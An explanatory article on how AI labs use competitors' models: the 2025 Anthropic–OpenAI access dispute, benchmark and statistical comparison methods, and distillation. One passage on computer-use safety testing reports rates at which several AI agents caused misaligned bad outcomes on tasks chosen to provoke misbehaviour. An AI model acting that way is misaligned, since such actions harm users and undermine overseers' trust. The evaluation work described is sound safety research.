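# How AI labs use rivals' models before a major release, and how that use is detected and restricted

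## The basic terms and the 2025 dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that train large AI models also use their competitors' models. Their staff use a rival's model to write software, run it through the same tests as their own models and, some accusers say, train new models on its answers. The best-known dispute over this practice began in the summer of 2025 between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The technology magazine WIRED reported on 1 August that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship model, on 7 August.

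A *lab* is a company that trains its own large models. In this dispute, Anthropic was the *provider*, the lab whose model someone else uses, and OpenAI was the *using lab*. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access through its *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its outputs. The model runs on computers the provider controls, so the provider can cut off a customer at any time. A lab gives up that power if it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this point in arguing that such open models are harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

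### Three accounts of the use

Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that members of OpenAI's technical staff had been "using our coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. He was referring to Claude Code, and called OpenAI's use of it "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude* quotes him at greater length.

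Claude Code is a *coding agent*, a tool in which a model reads, writes and runs code over many steps. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent edits the relevant files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. OpenAI makes a competing agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), more than 85% of the company used Codex every week in April 2026, in finance and marketing as well as engineering.

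WIRED's unnamed sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API, instead of using the ordinary chat window, and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. According to The Decoder, the comparison covered coding, creative writing, and sensitive prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. This is *benchmarking*, running a fixed set of tasks on several models to compare their scores. For the sensitive prompts, the comparison would depend on whether each model refuses and what it offers instead. Tom's Guide suggested that results could help OpenAI check its own model's behaviour and safeguards under similar conditions.

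Benchmarks of coding and other long tasks usually run a model inside a *harness*, software that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and runs its steps. Claude Code and Codex each have one, and outside developers build others. One of these is OpenClaw, which subscribers run on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Because a model's score depends partly on its harness, a lab has reason to run a rival's model itself, under the same conditions as its own, even when the rival has already published a score.

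In response, OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, told WIRED that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, since OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic.

All three accounts can be true, because they may concern different people doing different work. OpenAI was large enough to have had engineers repairing training software with Claude Code while a separate team evaluated Claude with a set of fixed prompts. Nulty's quoted words fit the engineers' work, and Wong's fit the evaluation team's. Neither spokesperson answered the other's point, since Wong did not mention coding tools and Nulty did not mention the internal tests in the complaint. The two uses may also have overlapped, if OpenAI's engineers tried Claude Code to see how their own coding products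 compared. The Decoder summarised Anthropic's complaint in roughly those terms, as the use of Claude Code for internal testing.

Some of the coverage did not distinguish between these activities. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, wrote that OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code to test GPT-5, and that OpenAI said it used the API for benchmarking and not to work on its own code. Neither spokesperson is quoted as saying that much. The second paraphrase matters more, because Wong defended benchmarking in general but is not on record as denying that OpenAI used the API to work on its own code.

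The two companies agreed on benchmarking itself. Nulty said that Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", and, like Wong, called this standard practice in the industry. If OpenAI had done only what WIRED's sources described, Anthropic had little to object to by its own standards. Its objection makes more sense if OpenAI's staff were also building things with Claude, or if Anthropic thought that the tests directly informed GPT-5's development. Windows Report's *Microsoft rival Anthropic accuses OpenAI of misusing Claude to train GPT-5* attributes the second argument to Anthropic, though Nulty's quoted words do not contain it. The argument has some force, because a team that finds Claude handling a self-harm prompt better than GPT-5 will want to train GPT-5 to do better, and the evaluation will then have guided development.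 But the same is true of almost any benchmark, including the ones that Anthropic promised to allow.

### What neither company published

Neither company has said how many OpenAI employees used Claude, how many requests they sent or over what period. Nulty's statement is consistent with either a few engineers using a favourite tool or an organised programme across the company. Anthropic also hasn't explained how it found out. Nulty said it was "no surprise to learn" of the use, which could refer to a review of usage records, a tip, or an account that OpenAI had opened under its own name.

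The largest gap between the coverage and Nulty's quoted statements concerns training. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI has itself warned against the practice. Windows Report ran a headline saying Anthropic had accused OpenAI of misusing Claude "to train GPT-5", but Nulty's quoted statements contain no such accusation. Anthropic's terms may have caused the confusion, because they give training competing models as one example of forbidden use, and a writer who read that clause beside the word "violation" could easily assume that training was the violation. The Decoder commented only on motive, writing that Anthropic's moves "look designed to keep Claude data out of competing models".

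Public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 on Claude's outputs. OpenAI has not published a full list of the model's training data. Anthropic could close an account without proving anything publicly, so its silence about training is weak evidence either way.

Anthropic and OpenAI also cooperated that summer, testing each other's public models for safety, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. The access that Anthropic withdrew belonged to a separate OpenAI team, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025).

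### What became of Anthropic's promise

Nulty's promise of continued access was ambiguous. Tom's Guide named OpenAI as the company that would keep its access, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. Neither company has announced how the matter ended, but OpenAI's later publications contain Claude scores, and the way OpenAI obtained them gives some indication of the outcome.

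Within about two months of losing its API access to Claude, OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the researchers ran each model three times per task. Three experts in the occupation then compared each result with a human professional's work, without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, and graders rated 47.6% of Claude's work as good as or better than the human's.

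According to a footnote, the researchers ran Claude "via the UI", meaning the ordinary user interface, because they wanted to include a feature for creating and analysing files. Using the interface is also what one would expect of a team without API access. The paper lacks cost estimates for Claude. OpenAI's researchers worked out the cost of their own models from API invoices, and use through a chat interface produces no comparable bill for each task. The missing estimates need not be a result of the cut-off, since the researchers could not obtain them for Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok either. The paper shows that OpenAI could still evaluate Claude in the autumn of 2025, but not whether Anthropic had restored API access.

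In April 2026, OpenAI published scores for Claude Opus 4.7 alongside those for GPT-5.5 on a range of public benchmarks, but gave no Claude score for Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI coding test. By September 2026, OpenAI had begun to fill such gaps. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement for a later flagship model, includes Claude scores on several internal tests. On one set of database migration tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, compared with 57.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 50.3% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI could not have copied these scores from Anthropic, which does not have the test. For HealthBench Professional, a public medical benchmark, OpenAI stated that it had "independently evaluated all Claude models".

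To compare safety in computer use, OpenAI built a generic harness around the tools available in its own API and in Anthropic's. OpenAI's software was therefore very probably sending requests directly to Claude by then, as WIRED's sources had described a year earlier. It is not known whether OpenAI did so under Nulty's promise, as an ordinary customer or through another company.

The last possibility exists because of *intermediaries*, companies that resell or route access to other companies' models. One example is Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several labs. A using lab may reach a rival's model through an intermediary, and it may also buy the intermediary. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude access of Windsurf, a similar tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to acquire it. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX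 subsidiary Cursor* that OpenAI later decided to stop supplying Cursor after Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought it.

Some form of evaluation access seems to have survived the dispute or returned after it. The public record does not show whether access was interrupted or, if so, for how long.

### The last weeks before a launch

Anthropic's timing drew attention because labs do a different kind of work just before a major release. They rarely publish their schedules, but their launch announcements describe most of the steps.

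Training comes first and takes longest. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text. The lab then trains it on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. By the final weeks before release, a lab has usually finished everything except this late training. It compares candidate versions, corrects faults and chooses one to release.

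Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations, brought in internal and external red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), added targeted tests of cybersecurity and biology, and collected feedback from nearly 200 partners with *pre-release access*, the use of a model before its public launch. GPT-5 went through similar steps. Cursor, Windsurf, Uber and the insurer Oscar Health were among its early users, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with OpenAI on its safeguards between May and August 2025, as CyberScoop reported.

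If GPT-5 followed this pattern, it was close to final when Anthropic acted on 29 July, and losing Claude could not have changed its training much. Tom's Guide wrote at the time that OpenAI had probably also finished its early comparisons, and expected the effect to be small. In those nine days, OpenAI stood to lose a last round of comparisons and, if Nulty's account is right, a coding tool that its engineers liked, at a time when they had little time to spare.

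Launch announcements commonly include a table comparing the new model's scores with those of its main rivals. In the table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used Claude scores produced by the makers of one benchmark, an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and results from its own runs. Of these, only its own runs required access to Claude, but a lab has no other way to get a rival's score on a private test. The access must also be recent, because buyers will compare the new model with what its rivals are selling at the time. OpenAI's table gives scores for Claude Fable 5 on internal design and data science tasks but leaves Fable 5.1 blank. The announcement does not explain why, though one possible reason is a lack of time before launch.

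A lab can also ask someone else to make the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) describes how the firm worked with Anthropic to benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch, on a version of the 220 tasks that OpenAI had published. The firm rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of wins is

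1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by nearly 150 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 70% under the formula. Anthropic had a favourable comparison with its rival's flagship in time for launch day without having to run GPT-5.2 itself. An outside firm's testing can replace a lab's own access to a rival's model for a published benchmark, but hardly for secret internal tests or an engineer's daily work.

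Pricing depends on comparison too. Providers charge publicly listed rates per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens; two months earlier, Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses, which differs between models doing the same job. Opus 4.6 used about 160 million tokens for the 220 tasks, or about 730,000 per task. Artificial Analysis found that this was 30–60% more than its predecessor used, but far less than GPT-5.2 used. OpenAI defended GPT-5.5's higher price by arguing that it was more intelligent and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4. Checking such an argument against a rival's model requires running that model on the same tasks and counting the tokens.

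Labs often release a model in stages. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April 2026 and opened it to API customers a day later. It released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, then to subscribers and API customers over the following days. Once a model is available through the API, any rival that still has an account can run its own tests on it.

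## Why staff use a rival's model before a launch

Staff at a lab may want to use a rival's model to write software, run benchmarks, or check how their own model handles dangerous requests. Each use sends different material to the rival and informs a different decision.

### Engineering work

An engineer using a coding agent sends the provider an instruction and the files, error messages and test results the agent needs. The provider's model returns edits and commands, the agent carries them out on the engineer's machine, and the engineer decides whether to keep the change.

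The obvious reason to use a competitor's agent is that it works better. Crouse quotes Nulty, who explained Claude Code's presence at OpenAI by calling it "the go-to choice for coders everywhere". In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that some teams at Google DeepMind used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini, one of Claude's main competitors, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. That month Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relayed a report that Google considered Anthropic's latest models better at coding than comparable Gemini models.

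Most evidence on the time saved compares coding agents with no agent, or with the tools of a year earlier. Researchers followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers through the company's early-2026 rollout of command-line coding agents. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) than they would otherwise have. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study, though merged pull requests vary widely in value. Google reported a larger effect on one complex code migration, which its engineers and AI agents completed six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google chose that example, and its engineers used Gemini for such work, so it doesn't show the value of a rival's tool.

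A lab with its own agent gains only the difference between that agent and the rival's, which these figures do not measure and which may be small. Suppose the rival's agent raises an engineer's output by 24% and the lab's own raises it by 15%. An engineer who had to switch to the lab's own agent would lose about 7% of their output, or less than a day's work over the nine days between Anthropic's cut-off and the launch of GPT-5. The loss would be greater on jobs that only the better agent can finish. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" before release.

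### Employers' own rules on rival coding tools

In 2025 and 2026, several companies that train their own models restricted staff use of rival coding tools for their own reasons, regardless of what the providers' contracts allowed.

Amazon wanted its engineers to use and improve Kiro, the coding agent it had released in July 2025. In an internal memo reported by Reuters, the company promised to keep supporting tools already in use but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools". The policy was awkward because Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and was selling Claude Code to customers through its cloud service Bedrock. One employee, quoted in Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, expected customers to ask why they should trust "a tool that we did not approve for internal use". In May 2026 Amazon opened both Claude Code and Codex to its staff. The Pragmatic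 Engineer described this as the end of a ban, though the memo's wording doesn't support so strong a term. Amazon said at the time that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro.

Google's restrictions had more to do with security. In January 2026 its policy allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects, whose code is already public, according to Storyboard18. A Google engineer had drawn attention by giving the tool a short prompt with no internal data. It produced a working prototype close to a design that Google had spent months validating, though she called the result a "toy version" that needed more polish. By April, according to the Bloomberg story, most Google employees could not use Claude Code or Codex, but a former employee said that staff could request an exception if they had a business case. The security concern is understandable because a coding agent sends parts of the company's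 code to the provider. But the rule also had a drawback. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), which carries the Bloomberg story, describes Gemini's coding features as scattered across half a dozen products, and some engineers as struggling to adopt AI coding at all.

Microsoft began opening Claude Code to developers, project managers and designers in December 2025. LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that by February the company was asking engineers to try the tool, and that the team building Microsoft's own AI tools for developers had been testing it for months. Microsoft then reportedly decided to cancel most of its licences and gave engineers until 30 June 2026 to move to its own GitHub Copilot CLI. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to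 GitHub Copilot CLI* considered cost the likely motive. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* noted that Claude models remained available inside Copilot CLI, so engineers could give up Claude Code and still use the rival's model. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* reported that Meta also limited Claude Code and Codex, but because it feared distillation.

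### How labs make a launch comparison table

To benchmark a rival's model, staff give it the same tasks as their own, along with any files and tools the tasks require. They get back answers or sequences of actions, the number of tokens used and the time taken. The graded results help a lab choose among candidate versions, decide what to focus on in the last weeks of training, set a price and choose what to claim in its announcement.

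The lab chooses which benchmarks and models to include in its public table. The scores can come from its own runs, outside testers or the rival's published results. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Not every comparison favored Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

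Copying a rival's published score takes the least work, but labs often run the same benchmark in different ways. For the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic modified the tasks and grading of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Instead of using those results, OpenAI reported Claude scores obtained under the official settings. On another test, BenchCAD, OpenAI reported Claude scores that reflected three modifications Anthropic had described. Astra scored 95.9% and Fable 5.1 84.3%, but the footnote on the modifications mentions only Claude. If OpenAI ran Astra on the unmodified version, the two scores are not directly comparable.

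A rerun can reverse the order of two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, in which a model carries out a scientific investigation from a command line, Anthropic reported 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Vellum. OpenAI's table has the same score for Sol but 21.4% for Fable 5, so each company's table puts its own model slightly ahead. Neither lead means much, because the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, was between 3.5 and 4.5 points for each model in Anthropic's table.

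A lab can't rerun benchmarks on a rival's model without access to it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a launch table that Anthropic published on 9 November, less than two weeks after Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had first released Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders and was still limiting access. Several rows of Anthropic's table had no score for Carbon. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Carbon 41.1%, but Fable ran at a higher effort setting. If limited access meant Anthropic had to rely on scores Google had released, that would explain both the missing scores and the different effort settings.

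### Effort, attempts and harness

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Fable ran at "Xhigh" in that comparison and Carbon at "Medium", so the setting may explain some of the 8-point gap. On the same benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored lower at "Max" than at "Xhigh", even though its average cost per task rose from $6.72 at "High" to $44.70 at "Max". A lab that tests a rival's model at only one setting may therefore miss the model's best result, even if it picks the most expensive setting.

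OpenAI dealt with this by reporting each model's highest score at any effort level. The rule is fair if every model gets the same number of runs, but it favours a model that gets more, because the best of five noisy scores tends to be higher than a single score.

The number of attempts matters in a similar way. On SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a compiled program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A table that gave Astra four attempts and Sol one would show a gap of 43 points, and the opposite arrangement would show 19. Nor can a reader convert one kind of score into the other. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task at every attempt, four attempts would have raised its score to

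1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 0.96.

The actual figure was far lower because Sol kept failing the same tasks.

Harness settings can distort scores as much as a mismatch in attempts. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. OpenAI called the lower figure an artefact. It could investigate because it had run the test itself, but a lab that copies a rival's score may never learn that a turn limit had halved it.

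The instructions a model receives also affect how it compares with a rival. For an earlier version of FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, and to follow each project's conventions. The message resembled part of the one Astra receives in Codex, and OpenAI said it had not optimised the wording for the benchmark. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, a gap small enough that a few sentences of instruction could change which model ranks first.

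A lab can compare models by running them all in the same harness, which isolates the model but may handicap one that its maker trained to use different tools. It can also run each model in its maker's own harness. That is closer to what customers buy, but it mixes the quality of the model with that of the software around it. Direct access to a rival's model lets a lab run both tests and check whether the models rank the same way in each.

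### When a three-point lead means something

Suppose that a new model solves 360 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, or 72%, and its rival solves 345, or 69%. If the lab knows only these totals, it has to treat them as independent samples, as if each model had taken a different set of 500 tasks. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.69 × 0.31/500) ≈ 0.029,

or about 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the observed gap, so the lab can say only that the true difference probably lies between −3 and +9 points. The rival might be the better model.

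Now suppose that the lab has the result for every task. Both models solved 330 tasks and neither solved 125. The new model alone solved 30, and the rival alone solved 15. Only these last 45 tasks, on which the models disagree, carry any information about which is better. If *b* is the number that only the new model solved, *c* the number that only the rival solved and *n* the total number of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

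√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(45 − 0.45)/500 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 points. The interval shrinks to between 0.4 and 5.6 points, which excludes zero. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur only about 4% of the time.

The improvement comes from no longer treating the totals as independent, which assumes that one model's success on a task is unrelated to the other's. If that were true, the two models would disagree on about 208 of the 500 tasks. In practice, models tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, but the totals do not show how strong that tendency is. Scores of 72% and 69% are equally compatible with 205 disagreements, split 110 to 95, and the standard error would then be back at 2.9 points.

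To run the paired test, a lab therefore needs the rival's result on each task. It can run the rival's model itself or get the records from someone who has run it and is willing to share them. Engineers can also read these records to see what the rival did on the 15 tasks that their own model failed. Pairing does not correct for a turn limit that severely handicaps one of the models. A model may also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a careful lab repeats the whole test.

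### Refusals and risky actions

To compare safety, staff send the rival's model a fixed set of prompts, some plainly harmful and some that only sound harmful. There is no agreed correct refusal rate, so the lab uses the responses as a reference when deciding how readily its own model should refuse. The lab is trying to keep its model from helping people do harm without making it refuse legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

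Suppose the new model refuses 30 of 200 questions about medication and a rival's model refuses 5. The lab now has a short list of answers to read closely. It can't yet conclude that its own model is too strict, because the rival's model may be too permissive.

A provider's safeguards also make refusals hard to interpret. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it used Claude Opus 5's answers where Anthropic's system refused a request to Fable 5.1. A refusal from Fable may come from its safeguards rather than the underlying model. Anthropic offers the same model to approved organisations under the name Mythos, without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A rival with an ordinary account sees only the combined behaviour of model and safeguards, which is enough to compare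 products but reveals less about how Anthropic trained the model to respond.

An agent's safety depends on its actions as well as its answers. OpenAI selected computer-use tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often each model caused a bad outcome. The rate was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5, 18.3% for Fable 5 and 22.0% for OpenAI's own Sol. OpenAI based its claim that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested on these results. Astra's lead is large, and the generic harness removed one source of unfairness, but OpenAI acknowledged that the providers' safeguards and computer tools differed. Because OpenAI owned the test, it could also have used earlier results to improve Astra, an opportunity Anthropic did not have with Claude.

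### Public scores and outside testers as substitutes

Outside testers, whose results on published benchmarks can substitute for a lab's own, face some of the same obstacles. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The safeguards refused some prompts and rerouted others to a weaker model, with a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. Some testers withheld their private prompts because Anthropic would retain the data. Testing with the safeguards off would not have solved the problem, because the public could not use that version and Anthropic could change the safeguards at any time.

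Cooperating with the provider makes the problem manageable. In its pre-release evaluation of Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) left Anthropic's default rerouting on and reported that other Claude models had produced about 4% of the output tokens. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the firm's general index, against 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later included the same index in its table for GPT-6 Astra, even though Astra scored below Fable 5.1. For a row like this, an outside score is arguably better than a lab's own because customers have less reason to distrust it.

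Outside test results can arrive late. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 through the API before release and recorded its observations on 23 September. Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version. The summary appeared 47 days after the observations, on 9 November, the day Anthropic launched the model, which was too late to inform a competitor's October launch.

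General scores can also obscure differences that matter for particular work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own operations. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's general index, but Astra averaged 17 points lower than Fable on these tasks. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A lab that used the index to judge which model would be more useful to its own engineers could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

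To assess a new model's safety, a lab can compare it with its own earlier models. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. A lab needs no rival's permission for such a comparison and can learn whether a new release is less safe than earlier ones, but it cannot learn this way whether a competitor has already solved a problem that all its own models share.

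## How a rival's outputs enter a model in training

A lab that distils a rival's model deliberately trains its own model on the rival's outputs. A rival's text can also enter the training data by accident, and a rival's model can influence training by providing tasks and grades, even if it provides no answers. But an engineer can use Claude Code for months without any of Claude's output reaching the models their company trains.

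### Distillation step by step

The lab first chooses prompts that cover what it wants the student to learn, such as competition mathematics or software repair. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. It then filters the answers, for example by checking a mathematical result against a known solution or running a program against tests, and trains the student on those that pass. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that a typical dataset has around a million prompts and that good prompts are often the hardest part to get.

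Chinese researchers have openly described how they train models on rivals' outputs. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), includes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

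The training step works on one token at a time. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the teacher's answer. At each position t, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before, written y_<t. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | x, y_<t).

A token in the teacher's answer adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training reduces the sum of these losses, which makes the student more likely to write the teacher's answer and, with enough varied examples, similar answers to new prompts.

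An older form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, uses more information. The student learns to match the probability that the teacher gave to every token v in the vocabulary, including the ones it did not write:

L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_teacher(v | x, y_<t) log p_student(v | x, y_<t).

Suppose a teacher model writing code gives "for" a 60% probability as the next word, "while" 30% and "return" 10%. A single answer shows only the word the teacher picked, perhaps "for", while the full probabilities show that "while" would also have been reasonable. If the lab samples many answers to the same prompt, "while" will turn up at that point in about 30% of them. Training on sampled answers therefore pushes the student, on average, toward the same target as training on the full probabilities, but it takes many more queries.

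A lab using a rival's model normally has to settle for the first form. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that the older form is impossible through commercial APIs because they do not expose the right information. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) does list token probabilities among the outputs an API may return, but an API that returned them for only the few most likely tokens would leave gaps in the second sum.

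Providers also tend to hide the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested how much worse a student model performs when trained without it. Jiang collected Alibaba's Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general instructions, and used them to fine-tune the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student scored 67.8% on 500 competition mathematics problems after training on the full answers, but 31.4% when the working was removed from them.

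Removing explanations from the code answers did not lower the student's coding score, presumably because a program contains most of the reasoning behind it. Replacing 30% of the teacher's answers with deliberate mistakes also did little harm in mathematics and coding, but it made the student worse at conversation. The experiment was small, and both models came from the same family. The student was also capable before training, so part of the fall to 31.4% may have come from teaching it to skip its reasoning steps, rather than from failing to give it knowledge.

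### Tasks, grades and stray text

A rival's model can write tasks for reinforcement learning, along with the checks that determine which attempts earn a reward. For example, it might plant a bug in a working program and write the tests that a repair must pass. The model in training still has to find the repair itself, so the lab mainly saves its engineers' labour.

However, that labour is scarce. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, the developer Beren (2026) lists the variety of these tasks and their resistance to cheating among the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. If a lab also trains on the rival's repair, this is ordinary distillation.

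A rival's model can also grade the student's attempts. In its February 2026 report on mass extraction, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way. The student gains some capability by learning to write answers that the grader scores highly, but each grade conveys little information. A score out of ten carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while a 1,000-token answer carries 1,000 bits even if each token supplies only one bit that is new to the student. Grades also can't reward an answer the student never produces.

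Lambert doubts that a lab could afford to use a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 for grading during reinforcement learning. But at Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million input tokens, reading a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $50,000, and a large lab could pay several times that. His other objection, that such grading is messy, seems stronger.

An engineer can use a rival's coding agent to fix training software without any text from the rival entering the training data. The new model may improve because the repaired software runs faster or wastes less data, but it does not learn to imitate the rival. Much of the use at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft described in the previous sections is of this kind. It saves labour, which can matter a great deal to a lab in a hurry.

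The distinction is hard to maintain when files that an agent wrote become training data. For example, an engineer might merge a function that Claude Code wrote, and a year later the lab might train a coding model on its own codebase. Nobody can reliably tell where the function came from unless someone labelled it or the provider put a hidden statistical watermark in it.

The effect of a rival's text depends on which training set it ends up in. A million stray tokens would be one part in 10 million of a pre-training collection of 10 trillion tokens, but one part in 20,000 of a fine-tuning set of 20 billion, the size Lambert gives for the open model Olmo 3. The lab would also have chosen the fine-tuning set specifically to shape the model's behaviour.

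Rivals' outputs also enter training data through the public web. Microsoft said it had trained a recent model to reason without borrowing from other models, but Beren doubts that the company removed all reasoning traces from its data, since they are "plastered all over the internet". Because a model can pick up a rival's habits from web text, it is hard to use those habits to prove deliberate distillation. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, including its reasoning. That is plausible, but the models could also have learned this from transcripts copied from the web.

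### Meta's guidelines for Claude Code and Codex

Meta wrote rules against accidental distillation while it was building MetaCode, a coding agent meant to replace Claude Code and Codex inside the company. The Information reported in June 2026 that internal guidelines strictly limited how engineers in Meta's applied AI engineering division could use the two rival tools. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output might end up in Meta's training data, which could cause "serious escalations with partner companies".

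Meta's engineers could not use outputs from Claude Code or Codex to create test tasks or for code analysis, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*. The first ban covers the tasks that Beren considers a bottleneck. The second may exist because written explanations of how a program works are good training material for a coding model, largely because of the reasoning they contain. Engineers could keep using both tools for other work, with more caution, and Meta still required human review. A reviewer can judge whether code is correct but usually cannot tell from the code whether Claude wrote it, so the review only helps if engineers also record which tools they used.

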